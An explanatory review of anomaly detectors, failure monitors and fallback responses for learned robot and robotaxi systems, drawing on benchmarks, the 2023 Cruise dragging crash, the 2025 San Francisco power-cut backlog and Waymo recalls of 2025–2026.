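*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated moon landing, and no detector was best on all nine. PEDM ranked anomalies best on average, with an AUROC of 87%, but took 272 of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score seen in held-out normal data, and scores in anomalous episodes often stayed below that until late in the episode. A detector based on time-series features had an AUROC of 84% and took 49 steps. The hardest anomaly to detect changed only the effect of the main engine, and the best AUROC for it was 64%.

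Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that many published results may be too favourable. A detector's score often rises during a normal episode, for example as the lander approaches the ground. If engineers compare scores from before and after a fault begins, this drift counts as successful detection. With this method, eight of the 15 detectors in the study appeared to find anomalies in entirely normal runs. The researchers instead compared each score with the score at the same moment of a fault-free run with the same random seed, and one detector's AUROC fell from 90% to 54%.

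A new detector, ACTI, compares how well one model predicts each transition forwards with how well another predicts it backwards. It had the best average AUROC of the 15 detectors tested, 95.8% across six environments, and scored a transition in 1.7 microseconds, compared with 222 for PEDM. But its developers recommend a version with only the forward model, which did about as well and raised alarms sooner. Averaging scores over 20 steps helped more than any other component they tested, adding 4 percentage points of AUROC. When set to catch 95% of anomalous steps, ACTI still flags 12.8% of normal ones, which is more than one false alarm a second in a system that checks ten times a second.

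All these tests use simulated robots and games. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) applied a learned transition model to a driving agent in the CARLA simulator, with encouraging preliminary results. Even a perfect dynamics monitor would not have raised an alarm when the CoinRun character ran past the coin, because the game responded normally to every action.

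### Unusual behaviour in traffic

The same idea can apply to other road users. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) trained a network on 5-second scenes from a 640-metre stretch of American freeway, each with a central car and up to six neighbours. The network receives 2.5 seconds of motion and predicts the next 2.5. The error for each vehicle at each moment is its position error plus half its speed error, and the largest error in the scene becomes the scene's score. An isolation forest then flags the most unusual scenes without human labels.

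The method found 388 anomalies that both time-to-collision (a standard risk measure) and simple statistical methods had missed. In some, a driver braked in reaction to a car drifting sideways. Time-to-collision is calculated for two vehicles at a time, so it can miss danger that arises from the movements of several.

Unusual traffic was only weakly related to measured danger. The anomaly score had a rank correlation of 0.31 with harsh closing, when one car rapidly approaches another, and −0.24 with the shortest time-to-collision. Lyu and colleagues correctly reply that such measures are incomplete, but that leaves no independent evidence that the 388 scenes were dangerous. The researchers also chose in advance what share of scenes to flag, 15% in the main analysis, so the number of anomalies is weak evidence of how common they are.

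Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, searched 100 hours of test drives on European roads for rare scenarios. They split the recordings into 6-second windows and summarised each by features such as weather, lane keeping and the relative change in speed. Braking from 200 to 180 km/h gives a relative change of 0.10, while braking from 30 to 10 km/h gives 0.67, although both cars slow by 20 km/h. Fifty untrained random networks transform these features before an isolation forest scores them. The transformation makes it easier to isolate windows whose features are unusual only in combination.

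Le and colleagues had no labels, so they checked the results against hand-written rules, such as severe rain on a dry road, and watched video of the flagged windows. Agreement with the rules shows that the method finds anomalies someone had already thought of, but the researchers acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about other anomalies.

Both methods are better suited to finding test scenes in recordings than to warning a moving car. Lyu and colleagues' score, for instance, can't be fully calculated until the predicted 2.5 seconds have passed. A patrol car weaving across every lane would probably produce a large prediction error in that time, so the score is one of the few signals that could be used to detect a rolling roadblock without knowing what the manoeuvre means.

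### Robot policies that are about to fail

Robot arms fail often and fairly safely, so researchers can test failure detectors on hundreds of real attempts. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and plan again. One monitoring method, STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. If one plan moves the arm left and the next moves it right, something may be wrong. STAC compares many sampled plans rather than one, which makes it slow.

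Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing anomaly score uses a network that gradually transforms camera features and robot positions into random noise that follows a bell curve. Observations like those in successful runs end up near the centre of the curve, and the score is the squared distance from the centre. Computing it took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled plans.

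The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing would give 50%. Their best score averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills. The alarms often coincided with visible events, such as a part slipping out of the gripper. This accuracy is useful for a robot arm, which can simply stop, but would be far too low for a car in traffic.

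A detector trained only on successes may treat every new task as a failure. This matters for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which people use for tasks outside their training. *SAFE* (2025) therefore trains on both successful and failed runs, using the VLA model's internal features. In plots of these features, failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region. A small network learns to recognise that region. In one version, it adds a number between 0 and 1 to the failure score at each step, so the score rises while the features stay in that region.

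In simulation, this version of SAFE had an AUROC of 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. The best existing method, which measures distance to stored features, also scored 81% on familiar tasks but only 74% on new ones. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. A driving version would need recordings of many failed trips, which are harder to collect than recordings of robots dropping pots.

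Both detectors assess the robot's current situation. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that predicts the features that would follow a proposed action and estimates the risk of failure before the robot acts. This could give an earlier warning, but the prediction may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

FAIL-Detect and SAFE both use conformal calibration, which turns any score into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. For example, engineers might calibrate the alarm on nine successful runs held out from training and accept a false alarm in 20% of successful runs.

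1. They record the highest score in each run: 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1.
2. They add one to the number of runs and multiply by the share that should pass: (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8.
3. The eighth-lowest score, 2.4, becomes the threshold.
4. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds 2.4.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the runs are ranked from lowest to highest. It exceeds 2.4 only if it comes ninth or tenth, so the probability is 2 in 10. This argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new run could just as well have been one of the original nine. It doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed or the scoring method to be any good.

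A single threshold suits scores that stay level, but a robot's score may rise every time it grasps something. FAIL-Detect and SAFE therefore use a threshold that changes over the run,

δ_t = μ_t + h_t

where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t and h_t is a margin. Calibration chooses the margins so that a new successful run stays below the line at every step with the chosen probability.

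The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit missed failures, so a score that ignored the camera could satisfy it. Stricter limits also require more data, since a 1% false-alarm rate needs at least 99 calibration runs. How often false alarms occur also depends on whether the rate applies to whole runs or to shorter units. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) applies conformal methods to individual transitions. At ten transitions a second, a 1% false-alarm rate per transition would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

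A distribution shift removes the guarantee. Suppose fog raises every score by 0.8 without causing any failures. Five of the nine runs in the example would now exceed 2.4, so the false-alarm rate would rise from 20% to about 56%. Xu and colleagues found that, in simulation, thresholds from familiar conditions still worked after they raised a camera by 10 centimetres in the middle of a run. But on real robots, with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, the same approach sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Some of those runs were slow and jerky, so the alarms had some basis. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a car has no such runs when it first meets a rolling roadblock.

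SAFE faces the same difficulty because it calibrates on familiar tasks and then monitors new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating on deliberately altered cases makes failure detection more robust to such shifts. Like domain randomisation, this approach depends on engineers choosing alterations similar to the shifts the robot will meet.

### Asking whether the scene makes sense

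*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to interpret what a scene means, which none of these scores represents. An object detector turns the camera image into a written list of what is present. The prompt contains a description of the vehicle's task, a few worked examples and instructions to reason about whether anything in the scene could mislead the vehicle. The model can then answer that traffic lights on the back of a truck do not control traffic, or that a stop sign on a billboard is only a picture.

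The language model judges whether a scene could mislead the system, not merely whether it is unusual, so a person in a dinosaur costume need not cause an alarm. In tests with a simulated car and a robot arm, the model identified semantic anomalies in ways that agreed with human reasoning. Its knowledge came from general text, so the researchers needed no recordings of trucks carrying traffic lights.

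The written list is the weak point of this method. If the object detector misses the hose, the language model cannot warn about it. If the list includes "truck, traffic light" without noting that the truck is carrying the traffic light, the anomaly is missing from the list. A vision-language model can process the image directly, but a narrow instruction can make it omit a hazard, as in Shin's tests. Shin's remedy, a second model that checks for omissions, raised false alarms on one in eight harmless descriptions. At that rate, a car that ran such a check every ten seconds would get a false alarm about every 80 seconds.

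*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model. STAC detects plans that contradict each other but misses a robot that keeps repeating the same useless movement. The vision-language model processes video of the robot and answers questions about whether it is making progress. Sentinel needs only successful runs and a description of the task. Lack of progress is a less reliable sign of failure on a street, because a car may be correctly waiting for a firefighter's signal.

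Speed is another limitation. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres during a two-second wait for an answer. AESOP therefore runs a fast check first and uses slower reasoning only for scenes that fail it. The next section explains its recovery planning.

### Choosing between monitors

| Monitor | Data needed | Earliest warning | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner ensemble (RIP) | Expert driving | Before the car acts | Mistakes that all the networks share |
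| Dynamics prediction (PEDM) | Normal runs, with actions | One step after the effect appears | Slight or slowly building faults, odd scenes with normal physics |
| Time-series features (DEXTER) | Normal runs | Usually tens of steps | Many sudden, severe disturbances |
| Traffic prediction | Unlabelled traffic recordings | After the predicted period, such as 2.5 seconds | Dangerous behaviour that is easy to predict |
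| Success-only score (FAIL-Detect) | Successful runs | During the run, 0.03–0.04 seconds per step | Failures that resemble successful runs |
| Failure probe (SAFE) | Successful and failed runs | During the run, under 1 millisecond per step | Failures unlike those in its training |
| Language model | A few written examples | Often seconds | Anything its description or instruction leaves out |

Since the monitors miss different things, running several together should catch more anomalies, but their false alarms also add up. If four monitors each raise a false alarm on 5% of trips, independently, about 19% of trips will have at least one. Requiring two monitors to agree would cut that to about 1.4%, but it would also lose most of the benefit of having different kinds, because some anomalies may trigger only one monitor, such as the dynamics monitor on ice or the language model at a rolling roadblock.

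## What the vehicle does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the car's response is safer than carrying on. Each of the usual responses depends on conditions that may not hold in an unfamiliar situation.

| Response | Safe only if | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continue cautiously | The car can keep clear of the hazard without identifying it | The car steers neatly round a firefighter who is signalling it to stop |
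| Slow down | Traffic behind can react, and the extra time is enough | The car slows for a flooded lane but still enters it, as in Waymo's recall |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The backup can still avoid danger from the car's present position and speed | The backup uses the same perception, which missed the hose |
| Ask a person | The car can wait safely, and a correct answer arrives in time | Hundreds of cars ask at once |
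| Pull over | The path to the kerb is clear, and nobody is against or under the car | A pedestrian is trapped beneath it |
| Stop in the lane | Following traffic can stop, and nobody needs the space | The car blocks an ambulance |

Companies rank such responses in advance. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, had five "degraded states", which are listed in its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a fault in a safety system, it completed its trip under stricter limits. Worse faults made it pull over, or slow to a stop while avoiding places such as junctions. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

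That ranking depends on how much driving ability the car has left, which works for faults such as a broken sensor. At a rolling roadblock, nothing in the car is broken, so a monitor that detects only such faults would let the car continue normally.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

The standard design for switching to a backup is the simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a high-performance primary controller normally has control, though engineers may not have fully verified it. A backup controller continuously computes a safe command, and a monitor switches to the backup when the machine is about to break a safety rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for learned systems because engineers cannot yet completely verify realistic ones.

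The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision. Suppose a car approaches a fallen tree at 50 km/h, the backup can brake at 6 m/s², and the monitor checks ten times a second. Braking takes v²/2a = 13.9²/12 ≈ 16.1 metres, and the car travels 1.4 metres between checks. If the tree is 18 metres away, the learned planner can keep control until the next check, because 16.6 metres will remain. At 17 metres, only 15.6 metres would remain at the next check, so the monitor switches to the backup immediately. The car stops before the tree even if the planner drives badly.

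This guarantee holds only if the facts used in the calculation are correct. On ice that allows braking at only 1.5 m/s², the car needs 64 metres to stop, and a monitor set for a dry road will switch far too late. The monitor must also detect the tree. The safety rule covers only collisions, so it does not stop the car from ignoring a hand signal.

Engineers disagree about when to do most of the verification. Some verify the backup and the monitor thoroughly before use. Others compute a backup path while the machine is running, check it, and keep the last safe path in reserve. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented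 collisions. With these checks, the backup can also be a learned controller, so it can be less crude than an emergency brake.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design from control to perception and has the learned and safety components exchange information. It favours different algorithms or sensors for the two components to avoid shared mistakes. For example, an independent obstacle detector could catch a tree that the main network missed.

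### Keeping several ways out open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system for drones and other fast-moving robots. With AESOP, the robot's plan allows for the time a slow language model takes to answer.

One system uses a fast nearest-neighbour detector to compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a scene's description). If the detector raises an alarm, a slower language model either dismisses the anomaly or chooses among recovery regions that engineers have defined, such as an alternative landing site.

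Meanwhile, the planner repeatedly computes one normal path and a recovery path to each available region. Let T be the number of time steps it plans ahead, and K the longest that the language model may take to answer. The paths must meet four conditions:

1. Every path respects the limits on the robot's position, speed and controls.
2. Each recovery path reaches its region within the planning horizon T.
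3. All the paths, including the normal one, begin with the same command.
4. The recovery paths share their first K commands.

The third condition means that at least one recovery path remains after one more step of normal flight. The fourth keeps every recovery path on the list open until the answer arrives. After an alarm the robot usually slows down, because high speed would rule out some of these paths. A car with this planner might approach the fire hose slowly enough to be able to either stop or turn into a side street.

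Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can meet these conditions at the start, the robot always has at least one recovery path and, within T + 1 steps of the alarm, reaches the region the language model chooses. They simulated a delivery drone in 500 scenarios, with a 4-second horizon and 1.5 seconds for the language model to answer.

| Planner | Runs that reached the chosen recovery region |
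|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Keeps recovery paths but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The 100% figure measures whether the drone could carry out the choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi scenes, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a recovery in 10% of harmless anomalies and 89% of dangerous ones, so it would have continued in about one dangerous case in nine.

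The system passed a small set of demonstrations on a real drone. When another drone occupied the landing box, the test drone landed on a second box, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but the language model correctly let the drone land as planned.

The guarantee fails if the language model takes longer than K to answer. The simulation's 1.5 seconds came from published figures for GPT-4. The researchers' own measurements averaged 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and 3.1 seconds for the GPT-3.5 model in their hardware tests. A car at 50 km/h covers 262 metres in 18.9 seconds. Newer models may answer sooner, but a network delay can still exceed any limit, and Sinha and colleagues don't say what the robot should do then. If the detector flags the usual 5% of normal observations, false alarms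 could also keep a car slowed down and waiting much of the time.

### When pulling over caused the harm

AESOP's proof assumes that the recovery regions are safe. For a car, the usual choice is a minimal risk condition at the side of the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the risk need not be minimal despite the name.

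On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco injured a pedestrian while trying to reach such a condition. She was crossing against the signal and had paused in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. Exponent, an engineering consultancy working for Cruise, reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data. Times are measured from the robotaxi's contact with her.

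| Time | Event | The robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The pedestrian is in the Nissan's path | Predicts paths consistent with a collision, but checks only for conflicts with its own path |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Continues at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi is about to hit her | Detects occupied space, then brakes and steers right |
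| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It stops, with her underneath | Does not accept this as a stopping place |
| 1.83 s | It moves off | Begins to pull over |
| 5.8 s | It is dragging her | Detects mismatched wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good | |

The car pulled over because of two errors. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors. They detected only her raised leg, which was towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and treated the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane edge wrong, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

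The car dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. The wheel-speed alarm was a crude check on the car's motion that did not depend on recognising a person. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

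Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. It calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the first impact, but concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have reacted in time. Koopman is more critical because the car had tracked a pedestrian stranded in traffic and did not treat her presence as a warning. Both agree that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before it did so.

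Cruise's cars pulled over after some collisions because a car left in a live lane can cause another crash. According to the company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), they pulled over in many cases and stayed still in others, depending on the impact. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, or two to 20 times in 200 million miles of fleet driving. Its software update would have kept the car still on 2 October.

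California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company stopped its driverless fleet two days later. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that the company's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash but did not point it out to regulators. They had relied on showing a video, which some officials probably could not see properly because of connection problems.

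### Asking a person

Remote assistants usually answer a car's question, approve a manoeuvre or suggest a path, while the car continues to drive itself. Asking them for help is sensible for a semantic anomaly such as a rolling roadblock, which a person can recognise from a video feed, but it is far too slow when a pedestrian is thrown into the lane.

Little is public about how often cars need this help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies in February 2026, and all seven refused to disclose the rate, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Tesla said its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. They make up half of its remote workforce and must hold a local driving licence, but don't need an American one.

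The one-way delay between a Waymo car and a remote assistant averaged 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Other companies that answered reported averages of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Markey's office treats the longer delays as a danger, and they could be for a moving car, which travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds at 50 km/h. For a stationary car that needs permission to cross a junction, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than how long the car waits for a free assistant and whether the answer is right.

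All seven companies said that their cars would reject dangerous advice. But the report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car asks for help mainly when it can't judge the scene reliably itself, so it is least able to reject bad advice where assistance is most useful. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important redundancy, but asks the regulator to investigate it.

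### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a check from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion.

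Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, lasting two minutes or more according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once, though some reports treat 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

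The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said it had not stopped sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The electricity company had also estimated that power would return sooner than it did.

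### Why the backlog grew

Remote assistance works with few staff as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 assistants, who can each handle 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total. On a normal day each car sends an average of 0.5 requests an hour, or 500 across the fleet. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will usually be between about 455 and 545, which the assistants can handle.

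In a power cut, every car meets the same problem at once. If the rate rises to 3 requests per car per hour, 3,000 arrive each hour and the backlog initially grows by 2,400 an hour. The growth slows because waiting cars send no further requests. The backlog levels off when only 200 cars are still driving, because they send 600 requests an hour, which is as many as can be answered. The other 800 cars are stopped, and each waits an average of 80 minutes.

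The company in this example would need 100 assistants to keep up, five times its normal staff. It could instead cut requests to 0.6 per car per hour. Waymo did some of both. It had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it began sending cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures and said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it gave no figure for the extra staff. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars.

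Critics differ on what failed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to be at fault, and called the event an "operational management failure". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, puts more of the blame on the fallback itself, and argues that a pause in a live lane should not count as a minimal risk condition if a human driver would not pause there. Smith also suspects that companies manage their queues poorly. Some Waymo cars were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

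Both criticisms have merit. The queue was an operational problem, but it could block streets only because the cars' design let them wait there. Telling cars to move on when no answer comes would bring back the danger in the Cruise collision, where the car should have stayed still. A better rule would depend on why the car had stopped. A car at a dark signal with a clear view could pull over by itself after a short wait, while one that had just hit something would stay where it was.

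### Rules on response times

From 1 July 2026, AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds, KQED reports. The law also provides for emergency geofencing, in which officials tell driverless cars to keep out of an area. In May, at the request of staff at the state's public utilities commission, Waymo supplied more information about rider safety during operational disruptions, according to a letter from the commission (CPUC, 2026).

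A stalled car can still block the road after a quick answer on the phone. A deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move the car, so firefighters have to do it. A geofence could keep cars away in the first place, but only after officials have issued it and the cars have received it. At the hearing, Waymo would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices.

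Waymo's update deals with power cuts, which the company can now anticipate, but an earthquake or a widespread flood could make hundreds of cars request help with a problem the update doesn't cover. Smith points out that if a disaster also took down wireless communications, the cars would receive no remote assistance. Each would then have to get out of the way using only its own sensors and software.

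## Robotaxi failures of 2025 and 2026, traced to the part that failed

In the San Francisco power cut, robotaxis caused trouble by stopping and staying where they were. The main robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 were instead for cars that drove on when they should have stopped or stayed stopped.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually sends new software to the cars or limits where they may drive, rather than repairing them in a workshop. Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on school buses, flooding and work zones. The causes below come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects and events and, for the two recalls of November 2026, from press accounts of the filings.

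| Recall | Vehicles | What the car did | Part that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove past it | Prediction, combined with a rule against blocking buses |
| Flooded road (26E026) | 3,791 | Detected the water and drove on slowly | Choice of response |
| Freeway work zones (26E035) | 3,871 | Entered closed ramps and lanes at speed | Recognition, ranking of hazards, or both |
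| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Recognition, according to press accounts |
| Police hand signals (26E087) | 4,488 | Stopped for an officer, then moved off | Memory of the command |
| Smoke (Zoox) | Over 100 | Drove into an emergency scene | Recognition |

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software acting together. One was an existing feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The other was a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, in a release dated 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the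 new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

This can happen in a planner that weighs penalties. Suppose blocking a bus has a penalty of 10 and driving past a stopped school bus has a penalty of 3. If the predictor gives a 10% chance that the car is in the bus's way, waiting has an expected penalty of 1, so the car waits. If a new predictor gives 40% for the same scene, waiting has an expected penalty of 4, so the car goes. The planner is unchanged, and the new predictor may even be more accurate on average. After Waymo's update, clearing the way for another vehicle no longer outranks staying still for a school bus.

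The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses the cars passed. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

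These cars had encountered school buses before, and the feature that made them drive on had previously existed without causing this behaviour. An update meant to improve prediction broke something that had worked, which engineers call a regression. Testing behaviour around school buses directly, the kind of test D'Amour and colleagues recommend, might have caught it.

### Water and smoke

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded road with a 40 mph limit but drove on. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather. Waymo did not explain in its filing why the defect affects only faster roads. The software may have required stronger evidence before stopping on those roads because a car that stops in a fast lane could be hit from behind.

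Waymo's interim remedy did not change that response. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to rule out driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Keeping the cars out of deep water then depended on accurate forecasts for each street, and the forecasts were not always accurate. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report.

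The filing's chronology begins on 20 April, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April. Reviewing that earlier incident might have led to the same restrictions 16 days sooner.

The fault at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was in perception rather than planning. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Zoox recalled its vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. Engadget gives no cause beyond a software glitch. Smoke is hard for any detector that draws boxes around objects, because it has no fixed outline. Engineers also have reason to make a car tolerate thin clouds, since it would otherwise brake for exhaust steam on cold mornings. Better planning priorities would not have helped the Zoox car, unlike the Waymo car in San Antonio, which already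 had the information it needed.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two kinds of entry. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs that the software did not recognise and into planned work zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off the next lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

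Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, described signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. "And it sped up," Slade said of the car, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

A row of cones closes a lane only by convention, since a car can easily fit through the gaps. A planner that mainly avoids collisions may even rate the closed lane as the safest place on the road, because it's often empty while traffic brakes and merges in the open lanes. The burning vehicle beside clear lanes poses the same difficulty.

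The filing is unclear about how many of the seven cars had recognised the work zone, which matters because the two possible faults need different repairs. More training images of cones would help a car that does not recognise a closure, but not one that recognises it and still ranks a merging lorry as the worse hazard. The June update covered both faults. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a work zone, which limits the harm if the other changes fail to keep them out. Waymo gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had driven into a work zone.

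### Police hand signals

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car was in a collision when it moved off after cross-traffic hid the officer who had stopped it. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that the car had obeyed the officer's signal and come to a full stop at the line. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo traced the collision to software that did not reliably retain a command while the person who gave it was out of sight, and that Waymo knows of no other collision from this fault.

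If a program works out right of way afresh from each view, nothing keeps the car waiting once the officer is out of sight. The program has to store "stop" as a fact about the junction until something cancels it, and choosing what cancels it is the hard part. A wave from the officer should, but the officer might also finish work and leave while a bus blocks the view, and a car that required a wave would then wait indefinitely. If "stop" instead expired after ten seconds, the car would move too soon when a passing lorry blocked the view for fifteen.

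The car had read the signal correctly, so a benchmark of single images would not reveal the fault. To expose it, testers must hide the officer partway through the test and check what the car does next.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November. AutoSpies attributes the delay in part to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle traffic that people direct by hand.

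### The repair loop

According to the filings, Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews a failure on the road and can restrict where the cars drive, sometimes on the same day, while engineers look for the cause. The engineers then write a software change, validate it and release it in stages, and the company lifts the restriction. A separate Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall.

| Problem | First known event | First change to the fleet | What happened afterwards |
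|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Software update from 5 November 2025 | Cars passed more buses, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads | 4 April 2026 | Limits by weather and place, 20 April | Cars entered flooded streets in May |
| Freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions after a review that began on 20 April | Seven entries on 18 May, then 11 closed-lane entries in October and November |
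| Hand signals | 8 May 2026 | Software update from mid-September | No further collision reported |

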